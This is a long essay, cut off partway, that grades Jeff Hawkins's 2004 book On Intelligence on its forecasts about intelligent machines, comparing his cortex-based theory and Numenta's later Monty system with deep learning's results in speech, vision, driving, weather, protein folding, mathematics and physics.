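# Jeff Hawkins's On Intelligence (2004): its predictions about intelligent machines and how they resolved

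## What did On Intelligence say intelligence is, and what did it forecast?

*On Intelligence* (2004), by Jeff Hawkins and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee, is a popular science book about how the brain produces intelligence and how engineers might build machines that work the same way. It is written in the first person, in Hawkins's voice. Hawkins is an electrical engineer who started Palm Computing and Handspring and designed the PalmPilot hand-held computer and the Treo phone. In August 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute to work on theories of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain.

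Most of On Intelligence is a theory of the neocortex (cortex for short), which Hawkins takes to be the seat of intelligence. The last chapter discusses when intelligent machines will arrive, what they will do and whether anyone should fear them. Hawkins thought that artificial intelligence had failed for half a century because its researchers tried to copy human behaviour without first asking what intelligence is. He wanted to answer that question first, and later founded a company, Numenta, to develop his theory. The forecasts make little sense without that theory.

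### One procedure for the whole cortex

The human neocortex is a six-layered sheet two millimetres thick and, when spread flat, about the size of a large dinner napkin. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the parts that handle sight, hearing, touch and movement look nearly alike. He suggested they all perform the same basic operation, and that the visual area is visual only because of what connects to it. Hawkins calls this probably the most important discovery in neuroscience. If every region runs the same learning procedure, the cortical algorithm, then an engineer has to copy only one procedure instead of hundreds, and can feed it any kind of input.

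Researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, and the animals developed working visual pathways there. People blind from birth use the rear of the cortex, normally a visual area, to read braille. These results show that cortical tissue is very adaptable, but they don't establish that it runs exactly one algorithm or identify what that algorithm would be. Hawkins moves rather quickly from Mountcastle's suggestion to stating flatly that Mountcastle was right.

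### Memory and prediction

Hawkins says the brain's algorithm is a kind of memory, and he bases his argument on the slowness of neurons. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and reset. In half a second or less, a person can tell whether a photograph contains a cat, so the signal can pass through a chain of at most a hundred neurons. No conventional program does anything useful in a hundred steps. Hawkins concludes that the brain retrieves the answer from memory instead of computing it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a many-layered artificial neural network also gets from picture to label in a limited number of successive stages. The hundred-step limit is therefore stronger evidence against step-by-step programs than against networks.

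Hawkins says cortical memory differs from a hard disk in four ways. It stores sequences, which is why people who can easily recite the alphabet stumble when they try it backwards. It completes partial patterns, so seeing a pair of small shoes sticking out from behind the curtains brings the whole child to mind. It keeps invariant representations, which are stored patterns that stay the same when the details of the input change. Hawkins's best example is that a listener recognizes "Over the Rainbow" in a new key even though every note may differ from the version they know, so the memory must store the intervals between the notes rather than the notes themselves. Finally, cortical memory forms a hierarchy, in which lower regions deal with small, fast-changing things such as edges and single sounds, while higher regions deal with faces, phrases and songs.

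Each region of the hierarchy learns sequences that recur in its input and summarises them for the region above. For as long as a learned sequence lasts, the region sends up a single steady pattern, which Hawkins calls the sequence's "name". The region above finds sequences among these names and sends up names of its own. In this way, the hierarchy builds letters into words and words into phrases.

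Signals also travel down the hierarchy, carrying predictions. To show how many predictions there are, Hawkins and Blakeslee describe someone coming home to a front door that has been secretly altered, perhaps by moving the knob an inch or making the door heavier. The person notices almost at once, whichever of a thousand possible changes was made. Hawkins infers that the cortex is always predicting what it will see, hear and feel next, in all the senses together and mostly outside awareness. Little happens when the input matches the prediction, but a mismatch travels up the hierarchy until it reaches a region that can account for it, and a new prediction comes back down. In this theory, called the memory-prediction framework, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict its next input.

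If the memory of a tune contains only intervals, the cortex needs some way to predict an actual note. *On Intelligence* works through an example in which each column of cells in a region stands for one specific interval, such as C to E, C to G or D to A.

1. A higher region has recognised the tune, in which the next interval is a fifth. Its signal partly activates every column that stands for a fifth: C–G, D–A, E–B and so on.
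2. The last note to arrive from the ears was D. That partly activates every column for an interval starting on D: D–E, D–A, D–B and so on.
3. Only D–A belongs to both sets. That column receives both signals, and the cortex predicts A.

Hawkins compares this to laying one sheet of punched paper over another and seeing which holes line up. The same matching can identify a half-heard word. The cortex imagines or plans by feeding its prediction back to itself as though it were input, and it produces movement by sending the prediction down the motor side of the hierarchy.

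Hawkins said he expected several of his ideas about the cortex to prove wrong and probably all of them to need revision. He saw several mechanisms that might produce "names" and could offer only his current favourite. But he stood by the framework as a whole.

### Intelligence without behaviour

Hawkins therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to remember and predict patterns in the world, whether in language, mathematics, physical objects or social life. He treats behaviour as a by-product of intelligence, so a person lying still in the dark and thinking is no less intelligent than someone who is acting.

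Hawkins argues against the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. He uses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. Someone passes in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. The man follows the rules for copying and rearranging the characters, and passes out answers so good that a Chinese speaker outside thinks whoever wrote them understood the story. Searle holds that nobody and nothing in the room understood it. The man corresponds to a computer's processor and the rulebook to its program, so correct output does not prove understanding.

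Hawkins thinks Searle was right, but he adopts only the part of the Chinese Room argument that says behaviour doesn't prove understanding. He writes that if the room contained a memory system like the cortex's that could predict the next characters and the next events in the story, "we could say with confidence that the room understood Chinese". He also accepts that a complete computer simulation of a brain would be intelligent, although Searle's argument applies to any computer running any program.

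This matters for judging Hawkins's forecasts because a machine can perform superbly and still fail his test. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He says it played chess without understanding it, much as a calculator does arithmetic. He may well be right about Deep Blue, but if good performance never counts as intelligence, then no success by a rival method can count against his claim that the rivals will fail.

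The book's definition of intelligence also varies. In the amended Chinese Room, intelligence depends mostly on prediction. Elsewhere Hawkins measures it by "the predictive ability of a hierarchical memory", which makes the mechanism part of the test. The difference matters for large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. Such a model is a strong candidate for intelligence under the first definition but a doubtful one under the second.

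### The forecasts

Hawkins disliked forecasting, and once walked on stage in a wizard's hat, with a crystal ball, to make the point that nobody can see the future in detail. He thought broad trends could be predicted, but warned that anyone who described in detail what intelligent machines would do was bound to be wrong. Hawkins and Blakeslee still make predictions on six subjects.

| Subject | Forecast | Hedge |
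|---|---|---|
| Timing | Intelligent machines will become fact during this century, and their abilities will grow rapidly over "the next few decades". Useful prototypes may come within a few years. Within ten years the field will be one of the hottest in technology, and founders will have started its Intels and Microsofts. | The prototypes depend on enough people taking up the work. The hot field is something Hawkins "hopes" for. The new companies carry no hedge. |
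| Rival methods | Conventional AI will go on failing as long as it ignores how brains differ from computers. Simple neural networks will do no better. | AI might lead to useful products. Not all neural networks are of the simple kind. |
| Near-term uses | Cortex-like memories will turn speech recognition into real understanding of speech. They should also let machines interpret what a camera sees and drive cars in ordinary traffic. | Hawkins does not say that engineers will "definitely" build these. Language at a human level may take many years. |
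| Surpassing people | Machines will exceed human brains in speed (by as much as a million times), in memory capacity, in the ease of copying a trained machine, and in the range of their senses. | The particular uses, from weather forecasting to protein folding, are "musings". |
| Humanlike robots | Intelligent machines will not act like people or deal with us in humanlike ways. Androids will stay fictional for "a very long time". | Robots with one limited job, such as self-guided vacuum cleaners, are feasible. |
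| Danger | Intelligent machines will be among the least dangerous and most beneficial technologies ever. They will not turn on people, threaten large populations or hand great power to small malevolent groups. | People should not rely on them too much, since all technology fails. Society may one day need restrictions, but that day is "a long way off". |

Hawkins is most careful about dates, a habit he learned as a technology executive. He is less cautious about danger, saying flatly that intelligent machines will not threaten us because they will lack the drives of the older parts of the brain. He is even blunter about rival methods. He writes that engineers must take intelligence from the cortex and that "No other road will get us there."

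Hawkins's case against neural networks was aimed at a specific kind, with three rows of artificial neurons. These networks turned one static pattern into another and kept no record of what had come a moment before. Signals ran backwards through them only during training, to correct errors. They lacked three things Hawkins wanted: a way to handle time, constant feedback, and an architecture that followed the layered hierarchy of the cortex. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, grew out of those networks and trains many-layered ones by the same gradual correction of errors. Whether a verdict on "simple" networks extends to these larger ones is open to argument, though the remark about roads suggests that it does.

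### How to grade them

Each forecast gets two grades, one for whether the technology arrived and one for whether Hawkins was right about what would make it possible. For example, if a car drives itself safely through a city using deep learning, he was right that such cars would come but wrong about what would make them possible.

The outcome grade records whether a prediction came true, judged by what machines do in December 2026 and also by the book's own date where it gives one. The grade depends only on performance, not on whether Hawkins would say that the machine understands what it is doing.

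The route grade records whether a forecast came true by the cortex-based route, meaning in a machine built on the cortical algorithm, or at least on a hierarchical memory that works the way Hawkins says the cortex does. A loose resemblance to the brain does not qualify, since Hawkins granted that the neural networks of the 1980s had one and still rejected them. Some of the forecasts, especially the one about danger, describe how cortex-based machines would behave. If nobody has built such machines, the route grade for those forecasts is "untested", which does not mean they were wrong.

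Both grades account for hedging, so a failed prediction with "might" lowers them less than one with "will". The grades exclude the eleven predictions in the book's appendix about which neurons should fire and when.

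## Did intelligent machines come when, and by the route, that the book expected?

The dates predicted in *On Intelligence* range from safe to bold. A forecast for the whole century is hard to get wrong, and even the prologue's "next few decades" is loose. At the end of chapter 8, Hawkins says he is "hesitant to predict" but then suggests a few years for prototypes and ten years for the field to become hot. His boldest prediction, in the epilogue, is that companies like Intel and Microsoft will emerge within ten years in "a new industry built on hierarchical memories".

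Another figure in the book, "ten to fifty years", comes from an informal poll and is not Hawkins's own forecast. At neuroscience conferences he liked to ask everyone in the room how long it would take to get a working theory of the cortex. Fewer than 5 percent said "never" or "we already have one", another 5 percent said five to ten years, and the rest split evenly between ten to fifty years and fifty to two hundred. Hawkins sided with "the optimists" without saying which ones, and his question was about a theory, not a machine.

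The ten years ended in 2014. AI was a hot field by then, and Google bought the London company DeepMind that January. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is a fair candidate for one of the new Intels, except that it used deep learning instead of hierarchical memory. OpenAI was founded a year after the deadline. Hawkins's ten-year hope gets a good grade for outcome and a failing grade for route. His forecast for "the next few decades" gets the same grades, because after twenty-two years the systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems use deep learning. His forecast about new companies fails because he tied it to hierarchical memories.

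In 2014 Hawkins set a new deadline for reverse-engineering the cortex, telling a conference, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe." *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, by the investor Jurvetson, quotes the remark from an EE Times report. The deadline passed in 2019. In Burger, Ahmad and Fusi's Microsoft podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Subutai Ahmad, the chief technology officer of Hawkins's company Numenta, concedes that nobody at the company expected the work to take as long as it has. A later remark by Hawkins, copied by a forum user into the thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, contains no date, only the word "ultimately".

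### Eighty hard drives and too many wires

Hawkins also asked whether engineers could build a memory as large as the cortex. He assumed 32 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and allowed two bits for each, enough for four levels of strength. That makes 64 trillion bits, or 8 trillion bytes. A personal computer's hard drive in 2004 held about 100 billion bytes, so a memory that size would take eighty drives.

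Hawkins's arithmetic is right. His synapse count is, as he says, a rough guess, and it may be low. In the Jim Rutt Show episode *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he says the cortex has about 150,000 columns, its repeating units, with 50,000 to 100,000 neurons in each. If each neuron connects to five or ten thousand others, as he writes in the book, the total is between 38 and 150 trillion connections. A higher count hardly matters for the forecast, since a single ordinary hard drive now holds 8 trillion bytes.

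A language model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up 2 trillion bytes at 16 bits each. Openly released models reached that size in 2025, and the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best ones. A parameter and a synapse are different things, so a model of that size isn't equivalent to a quarter of a cortex. A parameter has a fixed place in a grid of numbers, and its place determines which two units it connects. In the cortex, Ahmad says, only about 1 percent of the possible connections exist at any moment, and they keep changing. He cites a study of adult mice in which about 30 percent of the synapses in one part of the brain vanished every four days and new ones replaced them.

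So the brain stores information in which cells connect as well as in how strongly, and Hawkins's two bits per synapse cover only the strength. Identifying one cell among ten billion takes 34 bits. Adding an address of that length to every synapse raises his estimate from 8 trillion bytes to 144 trillion. A more efficient code would need less, because many connections are local, but his estimate still leaves out most of the information a sparse network has to store.

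He did see the difficulty in another form. He thought wiring might be the biggest technical obstacle, because a silicon chip has only a few layers of metal and wires can't cross within a layer. He proposed that many connections share one wire, as in the telephone system, which is possible because electrical signals travel so much faster than nerve impulses. Hawkins deserves some credit here, because deep learning got round the problem in a similar way. Its connections are numbers in memory, and a graphics chip fetches and multiplies them over shared circuits.

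Hawkins dismissed the belief that AI was "just waiting for enough computing power". Burger, who built hardware for neural networks at Microsoft, recalls that models used to be limited by the supply of carefully labelled data. Once they could learn from unlabelled data, the limit became the size of the machine, and companies began competing to build bigger supercomputers. The people who thought AI needed more computing power had a better case than Hawkins allowed, although many of them were working on the wrong programs.

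### From sequence memory to a thousand brains

Hawkins started Numenta in 2005. Its first version of the cortical algorithm, hierarchical temporal memory, stored sequences, as the book had proposed. It groups artificial neurons into small columns. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but each learns to do so in a different context. A cell that recognises what came just before goes on standby. If the expected input arrives, the standby cells fire first and prevent their neighbours from firing. If no cell was on standby, the whole column fires, which signals that the input was unexpected. This makes the method useful for detecting faults in a stream of readings, such as those from a computer server, which became its main commercial use.

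In the interview *How to Build a Digital Brain* (2013), Hawkins described Grok, his company's product (unrelated to the later chatbot), as a network of 60,000 neurons that emulated a very small part of one layer of the cortex and was a millionth of the size of a human brain. He was still "very confident" that its sequence memory was the core of all intelligence. A commentary from inside Numenta in Fortune (2023) names one outside user, the small company Cortical.io, which licensed the technology and in which Numenta owns a stake. The forecast of useful prototypes came true in a modest way, and by the cortex-based route, but none of them grew into the industry he expected.

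Meanwhile the theory changed. Hawkins explained on The Jim Rutt Show that thinking about prediction had led him to think about location. Someone reaching for a coffee cup expects a particular feeling at each fingertip, and the brain can only predict that if it knows where each finger is relative to the cup. He concluded that every column has a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, and records what it senses at each place as the finger or eye moves. A column senses only a small part of the cup at a time, but through movement it can learn the whole cup. Many columns build models of the same thing at once and vote on what it is. Hawkins set out this theory, called the Thousand Brains theory, in a second book in 2021.

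Hawkins's later theory overturns much of the hierarchy he described in 2004. It holds that even the lowest regions, which he had thought dealt only with edges and single sounds, contain models of complete objects, and that higher levels record how objects combine into larger ones. Hawkins had warned that his ideas would need revision, and his present view implies that an engineer who faithfully built the 2004 design would have built the wrong thing.

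### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project, now a non-profit separate from Numenta, is trying to build machines based on the newer theory. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) present it in *The Thousand Brains Project* as an "alternative, complementary form" of AI. Its first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-authored, reports the first measurements of what Monty can do.

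Monty senses an object through a small moving window, 64 pixels square, that records colour and depth. Its memory of an object is a set of points, each with a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour. To recognise something, it keeps a long list of hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation R and a location x on that object. When the sensor moves by v, the location in each hypothesis changes to x + R⁻¹v. Monty then compares what it senses with what it has stored near that location, and raises or lowers that hypothesis's score. Only a mismatch in surface orientation can lower a score, so shape counts for more than colour. The process stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or when time runs out.

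The team trained Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator, showing each in 14 rotations.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every object turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

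Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, which are deep-learning image recognisers. To make the comparison fairer, they kept Monty's sensor at one fixed viewpoint. After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50 percent correctly, against about 30 percent for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3 percent for guessing. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images matched Monty at naming objects but was poor at judging their rotation. When the objects came one at a time, the transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier ones, while Monty lost very little. Training Monty took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the pretrained transformer.

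The last figure makes Monty look better than it should, because it includes the transformer's training on more than 21,000 categories of image, which can be reused for any number of later tasks. Monty's resistance to forgetting is impressive but partly built in, since it opens a separate model for each new object and its trainers tell it which object it is looking at. The computation it needs to recognise an object also rises in step with the number of objects it knows. Still, deep learning is bad at learning a shape from one look, and these results do support the theory.

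They are also a long way from the machines in the book. The objects sat alone in a simulated space, and Leadholm and colleagues had not yet tested Monty on moving objects, objects made of other objects, actions that change the world, or learning without labels. The theory so far covers only static structure. Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors*, a design document, sets out how the team hopes to extend it to behaviors such as those of a stapler, which opens, closes and emits staples. On the practical side, Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists a robot hackathon and an ultrasound project. But Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026) shows the team still debating in January 2026 whether to write a paper about objects made of parts or continue development.

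The oddest gap is sequence memory. As *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out, Monty does not record the order in which it meets features, so it gets the same evidence whether it slides from a smooth area over a curve to an edge or back again. Storing sequences was the first property of cortical memory in the 2004 book, and nine years later it was called "the core of how all intelligence works". Other researchers have taken up the theory, for example in *NeuroHex* (2026), a coordinate system for machines that learn continuously. Hawkins forecast a hierarchical sequence memory, and nobody has yet built one on anything like the scale he had in mind.

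### The road that was supposed to fail

Hawkins predicted that AI would keep failing as long as it ignored the brain. This is the book's most clearly wrong prediction.

Hawkins's defenders could answer that deep learning never ignored the brain. The Fortune commentary traces it to Donald Hebb's theory of how neurons learn, and credits David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on vision with shaping the networks that process images. That history is accurate, but those ideas were decades old in 2004, and Hawkins had looked at neural networks and judged them inadequate. Later advances owed little to biology and did not require a theory of the cortex. Fusi, who works on language models at Microsoft, thinks older designs could have learned from the same data as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In his view, the transformer succeeded because it let information flow freely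 and ran efficiently on the available chips.

One part of Hawkins's theory did influence AI. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, has reportedly credited Hawkins with interesting him in the idea that a single learning algorithm could do many jobs given enough data and computing power. Engineers now use much the same kind of network for text, images and sound, which is what Mountcastle's suggestion would lead one to try. They adopted the idea of one general procedure without copying the cortex's version of it. AI has since begun to help brain research in turn, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) writes in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that the field now has better tools and models because it could "ride the wave" of advances in AI.

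In 2004 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that an algorithm that suits neurons need not suit computers, which in hindsight looks like the best objection to the book. According to Ahmad, the cortex runs on about 12 watts, with perhaps 1 percent of its neurons firing at once. Since only about 1 percent of the possible connections exist, roughly one possible connection in ten thousand is in use at a given moment. Leaving the rest idle saves a brain a great deal of energy. A graphics chip works best when multiplying full grids of numbers, and it gains much less from scattered zeros. Goertzel's point explains why the method that suited computers got so far ahead. It doesn't prove that cortical methods must run badly on computers, and Monty's light training suggests that some run well, at least with 77 objects.

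### Is next-word prediction the book's idea?

tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) is more generous to Hawkins. It argues that language models prove him right because they learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, but grants that he was almost certainly wrong about how to engineer such a machine.

The comparison has some merit. Burger notes that a language model in training changes little when its prediction is right and a lot when it is badly wrong, much as Hawkins thought the cortex learns from surprise. When the model writes, each token it produces also becomes part of its next input, and Hawkins explained imagination in the same way, as predictions fed back in as input.

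The speech recognisers of 2004 used a forerunner of today's language models, which relied on the probability that one word follows another. Hawkins called this "a very simple form of prediction" and the systems "still dumb". He recognised that they lacked people's ability to anticipate whole phrases and ideas as well as single words. He thought only a cortex-like memory could provide this ability, but engineers achieved it by training much larger networks to predict from much longer stretches of text.

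They also had a reason to care about prediction that didn't depend on the brain. Fusi treats a language model as a compressor. If the model gives the actual next word a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten bits when p is 1/1000. Better prediction makes the code shorter, and a model can keep shortening it only by learning the regularities in the text, including facts about the world.

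Hawkins's kind of prediction is different in several ways, some of which Ahmad sets out.

| | Language model | Cortex, on Hawkins's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The next token, from one final internal state | What each of 100,000 or more columns will sense next |
| How signals travel in use | Through one layer after another | Up, down and sideways, all at once |
| When it learns | In training, after which its parameters stay fixed | All the time |
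| Where its data come from | Mostly text and other recordings | Senses that it moves about |

The first two differences count against the defence, because the 2004 theory depends on prediction and feedback at every level. The other two are weaker than they look. Hawkins suggested that the makers of a smart car might freeze its memory after training so that every car would behave alike. He also wrote that an intelligent machine could sit on a rack in a computer room and that its inputs need not come from the real world. Movement became essential only in the later theory. However, the book does say that a machine would have to experience what people do before it could fully understand their language.

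Hawkins does not claim recent advances in AI as vindication. He told Jiemian News, in *AI will not destroy humanity*, that they seem impressive only because AI had made so little progress for so long. According to the summary of Life With Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent*, he regards deep learning as fancy pattern matching and not real thinking. That complaint is awkward because he explained the cortex as a memory that matches new patterns to old ones. He gives better reasons with Leadholm and colleagues: today's systems need far more language than any child hears, struggle to keep learning without forgetting, and lack structured models built up through movement. Those are real weaknesses, but deep learning still produced intelligent machines before the approach the book proposed did.

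Numenta has meanwhile found a use for its ideas in models like ChatGPT. In the remark that the forum user copied into *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, Hawkins calls ChatGPT a "more limited" form of AI and says his company has developed technology to make such models much cheaper to run.

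## Can machines now do what the book said they would?

Machines now do most of the jobs that Hawkins imagined for them in 2004. He described most of them as possibilities rather than firm predictions, so he deserves little blame for the misses and less credit for the hits.

Every success in this section came from deep learning, sometimes combined with ordinary programming, and none came from a hierarchical memory of the kind Hawkins described. Each therefore gets a failing grade for route, and only the outcomes remain to be judged.

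### Speech, sight and driving

Hawkins and Blakeslee made fun of the dictation software of 2004 with the sentence "Remember to fell Mary that the bog is ready to be piqued up." In 2016, Microsoft researchers reduced the error rate on a standard set of recorded telephone calls to 5.9 percent, about the same as professional transcribers. Hawkins also wanted a machine to understand what the words meant. His example was a parent saying "Move my daughter's basketball game on Sunday to ten in the morning." The machine would have to work out which Sunday the parent meant and recognize that the calendar entry "Menlo vs. St. Joe" was the game.

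An assistant built on a large language model can do this, so the forecast came true. The assistant turns the speech into text, searches the calendar and reads the entries it finds. Its training text covers school sport well enough for it to connect two school names with a game. If two entries fit, it can ask which one the parent means. Hawkins had also warned that understanding language as well as people do might take many years, and it did.

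Hawkins's test for machine vision was whether a security camera system could tell a visitor knocking on a door with a gift from someone knocking the door down with a crowbar. By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could look at a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and explain what was odd about it, which is at least as hard. Replacing the guard who watches the screens is harder still, because burglars are rare. If a system checked each camera once a minute and wrongly reported a break-in once in 10,000 checks, a company with 100 cameras would get about 14 false alarms a day and hardly any real ones. Machines can now describe scenes, as the book forecast, but they need a very low error rate to be useful for constant monitoring.

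Hawkins's smart car had to cope with "all kinds of traffic conditions", which meant anticipating events such as a child running into the street after a ball. The best evidence on whether cars can now do this comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half its miles there carried no passenger, which is a problem for its finances but doesn't count against its driving.

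Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes over 271 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The company also says its cars had 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

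Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is more persuasive. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, Texas, as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That's a fair complaint, but human drivers would have the lower crash rate only if the study had missed more than two-thirds of Waymo's crashes.

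Hawkins also got the sensors right. He suggested cameras, microphones and radar, reasoning that engineers should choose a car's sensors to suit the task. Waymo's cars have all three, plus lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They still drive only in areas the company has selected and mapped. The outcome grade is therefore good for city traffic and incomplete for "all types of roads".

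### The weather brain and the folded protein

Hawkins thought the revolutionary uses would come from machines with senses unlike ours. His main example was a "weather brain". Engineers would place weather sensors every fifty miles or so across a continent, like the cells of a retina, and connect them to a large cortical memory. The system would learn to recognize storms and fronts as objects and predict where they would go. By contrast, he compared the meteorologists' method of simulating the atmosphere on a supercomputer to computer chess, "dumb and without understanding".

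Learned weather models now work very well. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading physical simulation on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that simulation, put its own learned model into daily operation in February 2025. Hawkins deserves a good outcome grade here because he predicted that a machine could learn the weather from its patterns at a time when forecasters relied on physical simulation.

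But the learned models depend on the simulations he looked down on. GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather on a grid with points about 17 miles apart at the equator. No network of instruments is that dense worldwide. The European centre made the record by running its physical model over the past and correcting it with the available observations, so the model filled the gaps between instruments. The centre's operational AI system also starts each forecast from an estimate of the present weather made this way. Its researchers have experimented with a network that learns from observations alone. This network is much closer to the weather brain, and it gives useful forecasts up to about five days ahead.

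Hawkins also hoped that a weather brain would discover new patterns like El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Good forecasts don't show whether a network has done so. It may be using a pattern nobody has named, but someone would still have to find that pattern in the millions of numbers that store what the network has learned.

Protein folding is a clearer success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in 2004 nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain. Hawkins thought a superintelligent machine with specially designed senses "might be able to answer" the question. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements, earning a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's blind test. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

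AlphaFold 2 learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it compared each protein with its relatives in other species. Two amino acids far apart on the chain probably touch in the folded protein if they tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold 2 was not superintelligent and could not sense molecules directly, so Hawkins was right that a machine could solve the problem but overestimated how clever it would need to be.

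### Mathematics and physics

Hawkins goes further in the prologue, where he says without hedging that it will be "far easier" to build machines that surpass people in high-level thought, such as physics and mathematics, than to build the walking, talking robots of fiction.

The mathematical half of that now looks very good. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the error in a formula for estimating how many primes there are below a number x never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x log x. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later,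 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the direction, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He began with a simpler setting, then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made an essential suggestion. The work took months. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

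OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture fits one of Hawkins's musings even better. He noted that people have great difficulty with problems in four or more dimensions, and wondered whether a machine could think naturally in such spaces. The conjecture, from 1991, is that when waves focus, the most extreme focusing must be brief. The Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* by 张 (2026) says that one of OpenAI's models produced the proof on October 18 and that the proof covers every dimension. It therefore also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a space can hold needles pointing in all directions. Human mathematicians had proved that conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. The model may simply be better at the algebra, so the proof doesn't show that it pictures ten-dimensional space as we picture a room.

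Hawkins expected such machines to expand our knowledge, but some of the results are hard to make sense of. Torres reports that the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary form. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts a kind of raw research data, and the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret them. In his prologue, Hawkins, who dislikes complexity, quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős's idea that the simplest proof of everything already exists in some heavenly book. These proofs are not the simple kind Erdős imagined, though OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a problem Erdős had posed.

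AI is further behind in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, with and without web search, on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each take a world expert about a day or less.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
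| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average. The team first marked several of them wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Each agent ran only once on each version, so small differences in the table mean little.

In these calculations a physicist adapts a known method. Chandra and colleagues say that agents working on their own have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Someone must first propose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that into something to calculate, and in their experience agents do this poorly. The agents dwell on details that people find dull, and they don't switch to an easier but still interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. OpenAI's announcement in October included a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, exists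 as consistent mathematics. That is a major result, but it concerns an accepted theory, not a new one. Hawkins's prediction that machines would "outstrip our abilities" gets a high grade in mathematics and about half marks in physics.

### Speed, capacity, copying and new senses

Hawkins chose four properties in which intelligent machines would go far beyond the brain. The boldest was speed. Neurons work in milliseconds and silicon in nanoseconds, so he reasoned that a machine could think up to a million times faster than a person. He wrote that it could give a problem as much thought in ten seconds as you could in a month. His arithmetic is off, because a machine a million times faster would do about 116 days of thinking in ten seconds. Doing a month's thinking in that time would require a speed-up of only about 260,000 times.

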